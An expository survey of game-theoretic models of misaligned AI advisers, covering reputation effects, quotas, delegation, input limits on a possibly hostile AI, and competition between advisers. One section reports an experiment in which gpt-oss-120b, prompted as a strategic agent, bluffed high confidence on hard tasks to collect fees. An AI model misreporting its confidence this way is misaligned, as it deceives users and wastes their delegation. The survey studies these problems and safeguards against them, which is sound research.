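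Suppose γ is 0.9 and he thinks the adviser is good with probability 0.5. If good advisers reported truthfully and bad ones always reported 1, a report of 0 would prove that the adviser was good. A wrong report of 1 would lower her reputation to 0.09. Even a correct one would lower it slightly, to 0.47, because bad advisers would be more likely than good ones to report 1 when the state is 1. Morris shows that in every informative equilibrium of the first period, reporting 0 raises the adviser's reputation and reporting 1 lowers it, whatever the truth turns out to be.

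A good adviser who sees a signal of 1 therefore has a reason to report 0. She wants a good reputation only so that the decision-maker will use her honest advice next time. If the next question matters enough to her compared with this one, no informative equilibrium exists in the first period. A stronger desire to distinguish herself from bad advisers doesn't help, because the more often good advisers report 0, the more a report of 1 damages the adviser's reputation. Eventually bad advisers also have no reason to report 1, and the reports carry no information.

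Morris identifies three effects of letting the decision-maker learn about the adviser from her early advice. Bad advisers lie less, the decision-maker learns something about which kind of adviser he has, and good advisers become less sincere. Any of these effects can outweigh the others, depending on the parameters. In the example with two contracts and a patient advocate, the advocate lied less, but the user learned nothing about which kind of adviser it was. The third effect might lead an aligned shopping assistant that cared enough about future sales advice to stop recommending expensive products that were worth the money.

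An adviser's concern for his reputation can also lead people to stop consulting him. Arghal and colleagues describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki (2003) in which customers learn about a mechanic only by hiring him. If customers expect him to choose the repair that protects his reputation over the one the car needs, they gain nothing by hiring him, and once they stay away he has no way to show that he is honest. In a related model by Fanny Camara and Nicolas Dupuis (2015), an expert who advises against acting reduces what his audience can learn about him, so he gives that advice too often, and a better initial reputation can make him less credible.

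### The Confidence Game

Arghal and colleagues (October 2026) combine several of these problems in a model of AI delegation. A user faces a series of tasks. She can do each one herself, which always succeeds but takes effort, or pay an AI agent to attempt it for a fee that burdens her less than the effort would. Before she decides, the agent reports whether its confidence is high or low. It collects the fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails.

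She doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or whether its ability is high or low. An honest agent always reports its true confidence, while a strategic one reports whatever brings in the most fees over time. The agent's ability determines how often a task is easy for it. She sees whether the agent succeeds only if she delegates.

In the version the researchers tested, success is worth 1 to the user, doing the task herself costs her 0.5, and the fee for delegating it is 0.1. The agent succeeds on 85 per cent of easy tasks and 15 per cent of hard ones. A high-ability agent finds 80 per cent of tasks easy, and a low-ability agent 20 per cent. The user should delegate only if the chance of success is above 60 per cent, so with honest reports she would delegate the easy tasks and keep the hard ones.

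Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round of the two-round game. If the user believed that every agent was honest, she would take a high report as proof that the task was easy. If the agent then failed, she would blame bad luck, since 15 per cent of easy tasks fail. A strategic agent with a hard task could therefore give a high report and collect the fee without losing her trust.

In the last round, a strategic agent has no reason to protect its reputation, so it always reports high confidence if the user would delegate on a high report. Suppose the user thinks that honesty and high ability each have a probability of 0.5. Half of all tasks are then easy, and another quarter are hard tasks on which a strategic agent falsely reports high confidence. Two thirds of high reports therefore come from easy tasks, so the agent's chance of success after a high report is 62 per cent, and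 the user delegates. If she instead put the probability of honesty at 0.3, the chance of success would be 56 per cent, and she would do everything herself.

Arghal and colleagues divide her possible beliefs about the agent into "trust regions" according to whether she delegates after a high report, after any report, or never. (Dworczak and Smolin use the phrase in a different sense.)

In the first round, the agent weighs the fee against the damage a failure would do to its reputation. Suppose the user initially puts the probability that the agent is honest and the probability that it has high ability at one half each, and strategic agents bluff on every hard task. A failure after a high report then lowers her belief that the agent is honest to 0.13, and she stops delegating. A success raises her belief that it has high ability to 0.75 but, as in Morris's model, still slightly lowers her belief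 that it is honest, to 0.46, because strategic agents give the convenient high report more often than honest ones do.

An agent with this kind of fragile reputation bluffs on every hard task only if it gives the first round more than 46 per cent of the total weight. A more patient agent bluffs on some hard tasks. It never stops entirely, because failures would then look like bad luck again and bluffing would not hurt its reputation. An agent with a stronger reputation can survive a failure, so it bluffs on every hard task however patient it is.

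An agent can also understate its confidence. If it reports low confidence, the user usually doesn't hire it, so she never sees it fail. But reporting low confidence on an easy task benefits the agent only if the user treats a low report at least as favourably as a high one. In equilibrium, this requires her to think that fewer than half of agents are honest.

### What a language model did in the game

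Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. They told the model its true chance of success on each task, so any false report was a choice rather than a misjudgment of its own ability. They tested 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the first round, and showed the model each kind of task 20 times per combination.

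The model bluffed on 56 per cent of the hard tasks, reporting high confidence when the prompt gave it only a 15 per cent chance of success. It reported high confidence on 98 per cent of the easy tasks. The theory predicts that a strategic agent would always bluff when the user is trusting and the first round carries a heavy weight. In those cases, the model bluffed 72 per cent of the time.

The model's stated expectations help explain why it did not bluff more. The researchers asked it to predict its payoff in both rounds for each possible report. When its predictions favoured one report, it chose that report 95 per cent of the time. But when the user was certain to accept a high report, the model put the chance that she would at only 68 per cent on average. It also expected less than half of the next fee when nothing it did could lose her trust. A model with a more accurate picture of the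 user would probably have bluffed more.

The experiment is weak evidence about whether the model would bluff without encouragement, because the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a strategic agent, that its reports need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its payoff. The bluffing rate also ranged from 56 to 86 per cent across five versions of the prompt, and the headline figure comes from the version with the least bluffing. The results are better evidence that an incentive and permission to mislead are enough to make confidence reports unreliable, even when the model has perfect information about itself.

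A further test used real multiple-choice mathematics questions, on which the model had to judge its own chances. The researchers compared its answers when they asked plainly with its answers to the same questions inside the game:

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Share of answers correct | 73% | 67% |
| Gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers | 29 points | 14 points |
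| Share correct when confidence was 90% or more | 87% | 74% |

The game raised the model's confidence and made that confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. It also made the model's answers less accurate, which accounts for more than half of the increase in overconfidence. Arghal and colleagues could not identify why accuracy fell.

They then calculated how much a user would lose from the bluffing measured in the first experiment. If she took the reports at face value, she would lose 68 per cent of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Understanding the agent's habits would recover only part of this loss, because about 71 per cent of it comes from information that the reports no longer contain. This share rises to 95 per cent when she initially assigns a probability of 0.9 to the agent being honest.

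If every agent were strategic, a user who believed the reports would be worse off than with no agent unless at least 64 per cent of agents had high ability. A larger share of high-ability agents helps her because more of the high reports then happen to be true, but even if all agents had high ability, she would lose 36 per cent of the possible gains. These figures assume that the user is perfectly rational and that strategic agents always bluff in the second round. The experiment did not test the second assumption.

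### When people judge the pattern of advice

A receiver who gets no feedback may still try to infer an adviser's motives from the advice itself. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, argue that experts look biased if they repeat their advice and ignorant if they change it. Health authorities faced the second problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they first advised against masks and then recommended them.

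In most reputation models, each round brings a new question, so a change of advice means only that the facts are different. Kamijo and colleagues instead keep the question the same while the adviser's evidence accumulates. A hidden pot is equally likely to be blue or red, and three of its five balls match its colour. In each round, the adviser draws three balls, returning each before drawing the next, and sends a hint about the pot's colour to a guesser, who then guesses the colour. An unbiased adviser gains when the guess is right. A biased adviser gains whenever the guess is one particular colour, which is equally likely to be blue or red.

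A guesser with no other information should always follow the hint, however likely the adviser is to be biased. If half of advisers are unbiased, the first hint is right about 57 per cent of the time. If the guesser can also draw one ball of her own, which is right 60 per cent of the time, she should ignore the first hint when the two disagree. In later rounds, she can rationally distrust a change of hint, because it means the adviser's evidence is nearly balanced, and also a long run of the same hint, because a biased adviser would produce one too.

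Kamijo and colleagues ran the game online with 262 participants at Waseda University in Japan, over ten or twenty rounds. Nobody learned whether a hint or guess had been right until the end. When the adviser was a person who might be biased and guessers had no balls of their own, guessers followed the hint only about 75 per cent of the time, although the theory predicts that they always would. When the adviser changed the hint, the odds that guessers followed the new one fell by more than half, and each further repetition of a hint cut the odds by about a fifth. When guessers knew that the adviser was unbiased, repeating a hint no longer made them less likely to follow it, but changing it still did. This suggests that they took repetition as a sign of bias and change as a sign of ignorance.

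Letting guessers draw a ball did not measurably reduce their accuracy. They became less likely to follow wrong hints, so even weak independent evidence seems to have worked as a check on the adviser.

In some treatments a computer program replaced the human adviser. Compliance was about 6 percentage points higher with the program, with a standard error of 3.5, so the difference could be due to chance. The difference was 15 points among guessers whose adviser was biased, though higher compliance with a biased adviser is not obviously better. When the program might be biased, repetition had only about a quarter of the effect it had with human advisers, but a change of hint reduced compliance almost as much as it did with humans.

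Kamijo and colleagues suggest that people trust programs more than human advisers because they don't suspect programs of hidden motives. But the programs were simple, and the instructions told guessers exactly how the programs chose their hints, including that they made a mistake 10 per cent of the time. Guessers had no such description of the human advisers. The extra trust may therefore have come from knowing the programs' rule, and users of a language model don't know how it chooses its advice.

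## Can repeated questions, quotas and limited inputs discipline an adviser?

Reputation disciplines an adviser only if the user is unsure of its aims and later learns whether its advice was right. Repeated questions can still help a user who knows her adviser is an advocate and never learns which contracts were good, because she can limit how often it may recommend adoption.

### A quota on recommendations

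Suppose the user has 100 proposals and knows that 30 are good. She tells the adviser to recommend exactly 30, and she adopts the ones it recommends. An advocate gets 30 adoptions whichever proposals it names, so it loses nothing by naming the good ones. If it names the good ones, she earns 30, the same as with a truthful adviser.

A hostile adviser would name 30 bad proposals, and she would lose 30. Without the quota, it could have talked her into all 70 bad ones. If the adviser is aligned with probability α and otherwise hostile, she expects to gain 30α − 30(1 − α), or 30(2α − 1). This is positive when α is above 0.5, whereas without the quota α had to exceed 0.7. With the earlier mix of 65 per cent aligned advisers, 30 per cent advocates and 5 per cent hostile ones, she gained an average of 0.04 per proposal by following the advice. The quota raises this to 0.27 if advocates name the good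 proposals.

A quota may not discipline an adviser, because it only removes the adviser's reason to lie. If an advocate picked 30 proposals at random, about 9 would be good and 21 bad, and the user would lose 12. A slight concern for the user would make the advocate pick the good ones. But if bad proposals paid a slightly higher commission, it would pick 30 bad ones, just as a hostile adviser would. Lin and Liu's ratings with a fixed pass rate have the same weakness.

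The user also has to know how many proposals are good, but she usually knows at most the average rate. If each of 100 proposals is good with probability 0.3, the number of good ones will typically differ from 30 by a few. Under a quota of 30, the adviser has to recommend 5 bad proposals when 25 are good, and leave out 5 good ones when 35 are good. These mismatches lower her average payoff from 0.30 to 0.26 per proposal. She would earn 0.19 per proposal with ten proposals and a quota of three, and almost 0.30 with 10,000 proposals and a quota of 3,000.

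A wrong estimate of the average rate does more damage. If only 10 of the 100 proposals were good, even an aligned adviser that had to recommend 30 would include 20 bad ones and leave her 10 worse off. She could allow it to recommend fewer, but an advocate would still recommend 30.

### When the questions arrive one at a time

If the contracts arrive one after another and the advocate prefers earlier adoptions, it will recommend the first 30 it sees, good or bad. Margaria and Smolin (2017), in *Dynamic Communication with Biased Senders*, point out that this defeats simple tests of how often an adviser sends each message. In their solution, the receiver keeps a running account of how much the adviser has gained and corrects it from time to time.

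The receiver alternates between a communication phase, in which she follows the advice, and an adjustment phase, in which she ignores it and acts to bring the adviser's total gain back to a fixed target. For example, suppose the target is to adopt 30 per cent of contracts, ignoring discounting. If she has adopted 40 of the first 100, she declines the next 33 whatever the adviser says, which brings the rate back to 30 per cent. If she has adopted only 20, she adopts the next 14 regardless of the advice. The adviser ends up with the same total whatever it reports, so it has no reason to lie. If it reports truthfully over a long communication phase, the adoption rate will rarely be far from 30 per cent, so she spends little time on adjustment.

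Margaria and Smolin prove that if both sides are patient enough, an equilibrium can come arbitrarily close to any feasible average payoffs that give the receiver more than she would get without advice. In the proposal example, she could earn nearly 0.3 per contract from a known advocate whose advice on a single contract is worthless. She needs neither feedback nor a signed agreement. She loses an average of 0.4 on each of the 14 contracts she adopts unread, but she adopts them because the adviser would otherwise permanently stop giving useful advice.

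One of their examples is a planner who must repeatedly give a resource to one of two regions. Its value in each region is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and only the region's representative knows which. Each representative simply wants the resource. If the planner decided only once, she would learn nothing and get an average value of 1/2. If she guarantees each region half of the total over time, the representatives can be honest without losing their share, and she gets close to 3/4.

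The scheme fails if the state never changes, as when the user asks about the same contract every day. If the contract is bad, the advocate can say whatever it would have said about a good one, so the user must adopt good and bad contracts equally often. If she adopts with frequency v, she earns 0.3v − 0.7v = −0.4v, so her best choice is never to adopt. Margaria and Smolin show that in such a case she couldn't do better even by binding herself to a strategy in advance. The same calculation applies to a user who cross-examines an advocate for an hour before making a single decision.

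The scheme also requires that the adviser's payoff not depend on the state. Margaria and Smolin warn that with even a slight dependence, the adviser's best response can be far from truthful. A small preference for good contracts helps under a simple quota, but here it prevents the user from bringing the adviser's total gain exactly back to the target unless she knows which contracts were good.

An AI system may also lack the patience that the theorem requires. If training gave it no tendency to promote adoptions beyond the current conversation, the prospect that she might decline next month's contracts would not affect what it writes today. Giving it all 100 contracts at once would avoid this problem.

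### What a longer conversation can reveal

Unlike an advocate, an adviser with a moderate bias wants an amount that depends on the truth. More rounds of talk can then help, even with a single question. Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, characterise what two parties can achieve in conversations of any length. They find that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even though only one party has information to reveal.

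In 2004, Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed how this works in the repair game. Suppose the adviser's bias is 0.1, or $1,000. With a single message, it can at best say whether the right amount is above or below $3,000, and the receiver's average loss is 0.0308. In the longer conversation, it first says whether the amount is above or below $2,000. If it says "below", she sets aside $1,000. If it says "above", the two hold a lottery that neither controls. For example, they could each name a number at the same time and use the sum to determine the result. With probability 5/9 the conversation continues, and the adviser says whether the amount is above or below $4,000. She then sets aside $7,000 if it says "above" and $3,000 if it says "below". Otherwise the conversation ends after the lottery and she sets aside $6,000.

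The lottery makes it risky to exaggerate. If the right amount is just under $2,000, the adviser would like her to set aside about $3,000. Without the lottery, it could get her to do this by saying "above $2,000" and then "below $4,000". With the lottery, there is a 4/9 chance that she sets aside $6,000 instead, which is a bad enough outcome for the adviser that it stays honest. Her average loss falls to 0.0300, only about 3 per cent lower than with a single message, and a user who just keeps asking follow-up questions has no such lottery.

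Conversation can achieve much more if the receiver also acts in every round. In *Dynamic Strategic Information Transmission*, Golosov, Skreta and colleagues (2013) study an expert who sends a message in each of a limited number of periods, with the receiver acting after each one. They find that the expert can end up revealing everything. In the equilibria they construct, the expert first reports a group of possibilities that are far apart.

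Suppose an adviser with a bias of $1,200 tells the decision-maker that the right amount to set aside is either $1,000 or $6,000. If the right amount is $1,000, the adviser wants her to set aside $2,200. It would therefore rather she chose $1,000 than $6,000, so it is willing to tell her the truth later. If it had said "$1,000 or $2,000", it would go on to claim $2,000. The adviser also needs a reason to name the right pair in the first place. Golosov and colleagues explain that the decision-maker provides this reason through the actions she takes along the way. The adviser rewards her with more information if she takes those actions and stops revealing anything if she doesn't. If each message could only narrow the possibilities to a single unbroken range, full revelation would be impossible.

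Restricting what the adviser knows at the start can make this easier. *Dynamic cheap talk with static informational control* shows that in the repair game, a receiver who controls only the information behind the adviser's first message can obtain full revelation if the adviser's bias is small enough. These results show what conversation could achieve, but they depend on a known bias and on both sides following an intricate plan, so they are not a guide to what a user should expect from a chat.

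### Limiting what the AI can see

Restricting an adviser's information can also limit the harm it does if it is hostile. Fudenberg and Liang study this in a model of medical treatment. The payoffs are the same as in the proposal example, with treatment in place of adoption. A designer, such as a hospital, knows how often the treatment succeeds in each group of patients. An AI could use further information, such as scans or clinical notes, to choose whom to treat. The designer doesn't know how this information relates to success, or whether the AI is aligned or hostile.

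As a safeguard, she can fix the share of each group that the AI must select for treatment, which is easier to check than individual decisions. She can also limit the information in its inputs so that the success rate they reveal for any set of patients stays between a chosen minimum and maximum. If the minimum is one third, for instance, the AI can't pick out a set of patients of whom fewer than a third would benefit.

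Fudenberg and Liang calculate a best and a worst case for each design. The AI is aligned in the best case and hostile in the worst. In both cases, the inputs are as useful to the AI as the limits allow. The designer gives the best case weight w and the worst case weight 1 − w. The designs that no other design beats in both cases form a frontier. Along this frontier, she can improve the best case only by making the worst case worse.

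If the inputs are unrestricted, the frontier is a straight line with a slope of −1, so each unit gained in the best case lowers the worst case by one unit. For example, a quota of 30 proposals gives her 30 in the best case and −30 in the worst, and a quota of 15 gives her 15 or −15. Changing the quota therefore can't make the AI worth using if w is below one half.

Limits on the inputs can discipline an adviser. Suppose the treatment helps 4/9 of patients and w, the weight on the best case, is 3/8. With unrestricted inputs and a treatment rate of 4/9, the designer gains 4/9 in the best case and loses 4/9 in the worst. Her weighted payoff is −1/9, so she would do better to treat nobody. Suppose instead that she sets the lower limit at one third and treats a sixth of patients. In the best case, every treatment succeeds and she gains 1/6. In the worst case, a third of the treatments succeed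 and she loses 1/18. Her weighted payoff is 1/36.

The best limits treat information about benefit and harm differently. When the treatment helps fewer than half of a group, the designer should let the inputs show as clearly as possible who will benefit, but may need to limit how clearly they show who will be harmed. This is because an aligned AI needs to find a few patients who will benefit, while a hostile one needs to find patients who won't. When the treatment helps more than half, the designer would treat everyone by default, and the AI chooses whom to leave out. She should then let the inputs show clearly who will be harmed and limit how clearly they show who will benefit.

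Fudenberg and Liang's formulas give these designs for the proposal example, where 30 per cent of contracts are good:

| Weight on the best case | Lowest share of good contracts the inputs may reveal | Share of contracts to adopt | Payoff in the best case | Payoff in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 or more | 0% | 30% | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.6 | 6% | 25% | 0.25 | −0.22 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 16% | 0.16 | −0.11 |
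| 0.4 | 24% | 8% | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Below 0.29 | AI not used | 0% | 0 | 0 |

If we read the weight as α, the quota lowers the threshold for using the adviser from 0.7 to 0.5, and limits on its inputs lower it further, to 0.29. The gain near the new threshold is tiny, less than 0.01 per contract when the weight is 0.4. The weight is also not quite the probability that the AI is aligned, because the best case also assumes that the inputs turn out to be useful.

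The greater difficulty is knowing how informative the inputs are. A hospital might be able to withhold a particular test result, but a language model that reads a whole contract can probably recognise both good and bad contracts from the same wording, and its user has no obvious way to let it recognise only the good ones. Fudenberg and Liang leave open how to derive such limits from real data.

### Which decisions to hand over first

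With several groups of patients, the designer should rely on the AI first for the group whose success rate with the treatment is closest to one half. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, the treatment helps 4/9 of patients aged 18 to 39, 7/10 of those aged 40 to 75, and 1/10 of those over 75. By their formulas, she should use the AI for the youngest group if w is above 0.10, for the middle group if w is above 0.29, and for the oldest if w is above 0.44.

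This is because the lower limit can't be higher than the group's average success rate. In the youngest group, she can raise the guaranteed share of patients who benefit, among those a hostile AI selects, as high as 44 per cent, so the AI can do little harm. In the oldest group, she can't raise it above 10 per cent. If success and failure aren't equally important, the relevant distance is from the break-even success rate instead of from one half, adjusted for how far the inputs could move the estimate towards that rate.

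In the 2025 version of the paper, the AI reported how the inputs related to success, and the designer treated whoever the report suggested would benefit. A hostile AI could therefore influence both how many patients she treated and which ones. Suppose the treatment helps 40 per cent of patients, and an input identifies them. The AI could report that two thirds of the other patients would benefit and that none of the identified patients would. This report would match the known average of 40 per cent, but the designer would treat all of the 60 per cent who wouldn't benefit and lose 0.6. If she had to treat exactly 40 per cent of patients, she could lose at most 0.4.

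The earlier version's main safeguard was to give the AI only inputs that single out a rare group. If an input separates 1 per cent of patients from the rest and few patients need treatment, a hostile AI can cause at most 1 per cent of patients to be treated wrongly. In the 2026 version, the treatment rate limits the harm instead. Limits on how informative the inputs are, which had been an extension, also become central.

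These safeguards don't require finding out whether the AI is aligned. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) instead propose screening out misaligned AI systems with tests that the systems can't distinguish from real tasks.

### Listening to the adviser or letting it decide

In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the AI chooses whom to treat, so the designer is delegating a decision as well as taking advice. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) finds that someone who needs an expert's knowledge does better to delegate the decision than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

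In the repair game with b = 0.12, an adviser that controls the budget always sets aside $1,200 too much, so the receiver loses b², or 0.0144. If she listens to its advice and decides herself, she loses about 0.035. Listening is worse because the adviser's bias destroys most of the information in its advice, whereas under delegation the bias only shifts the decision. With a bias of only $100, she loses 0.0001 by delegating and 0.0033 by listening, even in the most informative equilibrium.

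She can do better still by delegating the decision with a cap on spending. The best cap is the top of the range minus the bias, which is $8,800 when b is 0.12. This cap stops the adviser from overspending on the largest repairs and lets it choose freely on the rest.

| Bias b | Loss from listening | Loss from delegating | Loss from delegating with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
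| 0.12 | 0.035 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

Full delegation is worse than deciding without advice once b exceeds about 0.29. Cheap talk already conveys no information at that point, so relying on it alone is never the decision-maker's best option in this game. Delegation with a cap remains better than deciding without advice until b reaches 0.5.

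The comparison changes if the adviser may be hostile, because a receiver who only listens can ignore the advice, while one who delegates is bound by the adviser's choice. A hostile adviser with control of the budget would set aside nothing for expensive repairs and $10,000 for cheap ones, for an average loss of 0.583. If the adviser is either hostile or aligned with no bias, the receiver should hand over full control only if α is above 6/7, or about 0.86. Restricting the adviser to amounts between $2,500 and $7,500 lowers this threshold to 0.72.

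Delegating a yes-or-no decision to an adviser is the same as following its every recommendation, so a user who knows that her adviser is an advocate or hostile should make the decision herself and decline the proposal.

Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the person who delegates worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Dworczak and Smolin's condition that a human keep the final say in high-stakes decisions fits this exception, because they are guarding against an adviser that may be hostile, which is about as extreme as a conflict can be. A user who knows that a booking assistant tends to choose slightly expensive hotels may do best to give it a price limit and let it book, but she should keep the veto if she thinks it might be trying to harm her.

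## Do several misaligned advisers give better advice than one?

In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) studied a decision-maker who consults two perfectly informed experts. They found that consulting both never helps if the experts are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions.

Suppose the first adviser on the repair budget overstates the right amount by $500, and the second hears this before it speaks. If the second also wants the user to set aside $1,200 too much, it prefers the overstated figure to the true one and has no reason to correct it. If it wants her to set aside $1,200 too little, the overstated figure is further from what it wants than the true one, so it has a reason to object. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), shows that consulting the two advisers in turn still can't reveal everything they know,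 but that full revelation may become possible if they can also rebut each other.

She could instead ask two upward-biased advisers separately and set aside the lower of their figures. If one tells the truth, the other gains nothing by overstating and loses by understating, so honesty is an equilibrium. But it is fragile, because if each expects the other to add $1,200, each will do the same, and she will set aside exactly what they want. Two advisers with opposite biases can't both gain from a lie, because any amount other than the right one is worse for at least one of them.

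Opposed advisers are useless if neither cares about the state. Suppose one advocate always wants the user to adopt a contract and another always wants her to decline it. She sees only their messages, so she responds to any given messages in the same way whether the contract is good or bad. The advocates therefore play the same game in both cases, and because one's gain is the other's loss, the expected result is the same. She would adopt good and bad contracts equally often, so she does better to decline them all. Krishna and Morgan similarly conclude from their own model that "a cabinet of extremists is of no value".

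### Asking each adviser a different question

In 2002 Marco Battaglini showed that two biased advisers can reveal everything they know if the question has more than one dimension. The receiver asks each adviser only about the direction in which that adviser's interests match her own.

Suppose the user must set a budget and a deadline for a repair, both measured on a common scale. The first adviser wants too much money and too much time, in equal measure. The second wants too much money but has no bias about time. The user asks the second for the total of money and time, and the first how much of that total should be money. The first can then get extra money only by giving up an equal amount of time, so it gains nothing by changing the division. If the first is honest about the money, a false total from the second changes only the time, which the second has no reason to distort.

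The method works only if she knows the direction of each adviser's bias. If the first adviser actually wanted 0.2 too much money and only 0.1 too much time, it would shift 0.05 of the total from time to money. The method also fails if both advisers are biased along the same line, such as when both care only about money.

### Competition between advisers that commit

Two opposed advocates become useful if both can commit to reporting rules that the user knows. Alone, the advocate for adoption could get her to adopt 60 per cent of contracts, half of them bad. But its opponent could commit to confirming a tenth of the good contracts and otherwise staying silent. When the first advocate recommends a contract, the opponent's silence then lowers her belief that it is good from 0.5 to 0.47. She therefore declines every contract the opponent hasn't confirmed, and adoption falls to 3 per cent. The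 opponent can exploit any rule of the first advocate's that leaves her in doubt about some good contracts. The first advocate can guarantee 30 per cent adoption only by committing to full truthfulness, so the user learns the truth in every equilibrium.

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study a more general game. Each adviser, or the company that trains it, first commits to a *conversation rule*, which determines how the adviser continues any conversation. This represents releasing a model with fixed weights. The user knows the rules, talks to each adviser privately for a set number of rounds, and then acts. The advisers all have the same information, and the user may have some of her own.

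None of the advisers has to be aligned, but some weighted average of their payoffs must be close to the user's. Let U₁ to U_k be the advisers' payoffs and u the user's. There must be non-negative weights w₁ to w_k that sum to one, and a constant c, such that for every action a and state θ

|w₁U₁(a, θ) + … + w_kU_k(a, θ) + c − u(a, θ)| ≤ ε

ε is the largest possible error in the average. Collina and colleagues give the example of medical AI systems from competing drug companies. Each system favours better treatment but also its own company's drugs. If every company takes part, the favouritism cancels out in the average.

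In the repair game, two advisers with biases of +b and −b satisfy the condition exactly. Their average payoff is −(a − θ)² − b², which is the user's payoff minus b². Setting c = b² removes the difference, so ε is zero. The constant doesn't affect the result because it is the same in both payoffs an adviser compares when deciding whether to change its rule. Biases of +0.2 and −0.1 also work, with weights of 1/3 and 2/3, but two upward biases can't cancel. In this game, however, competition doesn't improve the advice, because a single adviser that can commit would already choose to tell the whole truth.

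Collina and colleagues give another example in which competition does matter. A defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and a judge gets a payoff of 2 from a correct verdict and 1 from a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 if a guilty defendant is convicted, 1 if an innocent one is, and nothing from an acquittal. The defence lawyer gets 2 if an innocent defendant is acquitted, 1 if a guilty one is, and nothing from a conviction. In every case, the two lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's.

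Suppose each adviser chooses its rule as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer calls all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones innocent, which leaves the judge just willing to acquit. With both advisers, she earns only 5/3 on average, the same as if she convicted everyone and less than the 2 she would earn if she knew the truth.

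This is not an equilibrium once the advisers take each other into account, because the prosecutor earns 2/3 and could earn 4/3 by revealing the truth. More generally, whenever the judge earns less than 2, the advisers' combined payoff is also less than 2, so at least one of them would do better by revealing everything.

Collina and colleagues prove three versions of the result:

- If a perfectly aligned adviser could teach the user her best action, then in every equilibrium she earns within 2ε of what she would earn with that adviser.
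- If she can learn only roughly how good each action is, she can still come close to her best possible payoff by following a fixed script. She reports her honest estimates in every round and then chooses at random, with better actions more likely. Her information and the advisers' must also be substitutes, meaning that each is worth less to her once she has the other.
- If she evaluates all the advisers and then uses only the best one, she again earns within 2ε of what she would earn with an aligned adviser. This requires no assumption about how information is distributed.

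The second guarantee is very weak in practice. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the formulas require about 60 trillion rounds of conversation to keep the error in her estimates below 0.1 nine times out of ten. Shorter conversations might work, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

The third version requires the least reasoning from the user, because she never has to combine different advisers' advice. It also resembles a company trying several models and signing a contract with one. But the user must be able to measure how much each adviser's advice is worth to her, which is difficult if she never learns whether it was right.

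All three versions depend on commitment. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that cheap talk may become the more relevant model as AI systems retain more between sessions. Competition between advisers would then help much less, as the example of the two advocates shows.

### Testing whether biases cancel

To test the condition, Collina and colleagues looked for weighted combinations of language models' judgments that came close to a user's. They prompted gpt-4.1-mini to score 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset as an everyday person would, and treated these scores as the user's payoffs. The advisers were the same model run with 100 reworded prompts. For MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, the user's payoffs were average human ratings, and the advisers again came from 100 versions of a prompt.

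| | ETHICS | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in squared error from the best weights that sum to one | 52% | 71% |
| Reduction from the best non-negative weights with any sum | 52% | 75% |
| Advisers used in the second combination, out of 100 | 18 | 26 |

The reductions are relative to the best single adviser. On MovieLens, a simple average of the advisers did worse than the best single one. Averaging 100 advisers would have removed nearly all the error if their errors had been independent and centred on the human ratings, so the advisers must have shared some error. The ETHICS result is weaker evidence about people, because the "user" was the same model with a slightly different prompt. In a further test on survey data, combinations of nine language models matched individual Americans' answers better than any single model did.

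These tests measure average error, but the theorems use the largest error over all actions and states. A combination could fit well on average and still be far off on the one action an adviser wants to promote.

Collina and colleagues also calculated equilibria for small payoff tables with up to six advisers, in the version where the user picks one adviser. The user always earned at least as much as the theory guarantees, and in most cases adding a second adviser helped her significantly. These were calculations with known payoffs, so they don't show whether language models would compete this way.

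### When the advisers serve many users

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the same approach to users who want different things. A condition like the earlier one protects every user in every equilibrium if companies can give each user a personalised model, but it may protect no one if each company must offer the same model to everyone.

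Suppose two users face the same question, and each can either try to answer it or take a safe option. One company wants the first user to answer correctly, but cares more that the second takes the safe option. A rival company has the reverse priorities. With a single public model, anything that informs one user also informs the other, so both companies prefer to reveal nothing. Both users then take the safe option, even if it is worth almost nothing. With personalised models, each company would inform the user it wants to answer correctly, so both users would learn the answer.

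A public model can still serve everyone if each company's payoff is a weighted sum of the users' payoffs and the company can reveal everything it knows. But it may stop doing so when a new user arrives. In one of the paper's examples, a user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3 when the only company gains a second user whom it wants to take the safe option. With personalised models, existing users keep their guarantees when a new user arrives.

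Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on survey data, with demographic groups as users and language models as companies. The error was about 30 to 40 per cent larger for the stronger condition than for the weaker one. Among political groups, very conservative Americans were consistently the hardest to match.

The case for personalisation depends on each user knowing how the model behaves towards her. She would learn less about a personalised model than about a public one from other people's tests and reviews, so she would have to do more of the evaluation herself.

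### When the advisers share a bias

Consulting more advisers helps only if their biases differ in the right way. If every available adviser wants the user to overspend by between $500 and $2,000, any weighted average of their biases is at least $500, however many she consults.

Collina and colleagues show that the condition will probably hold if there are enough advisers and their payoffs vary independently around the user's. By their formula, a question with two actions and two states needs 254 advisers to get ε down to 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. Copies of one model add nothing, and the independence assumption is hard to defend for models that learn from much of the same data by similar methods.

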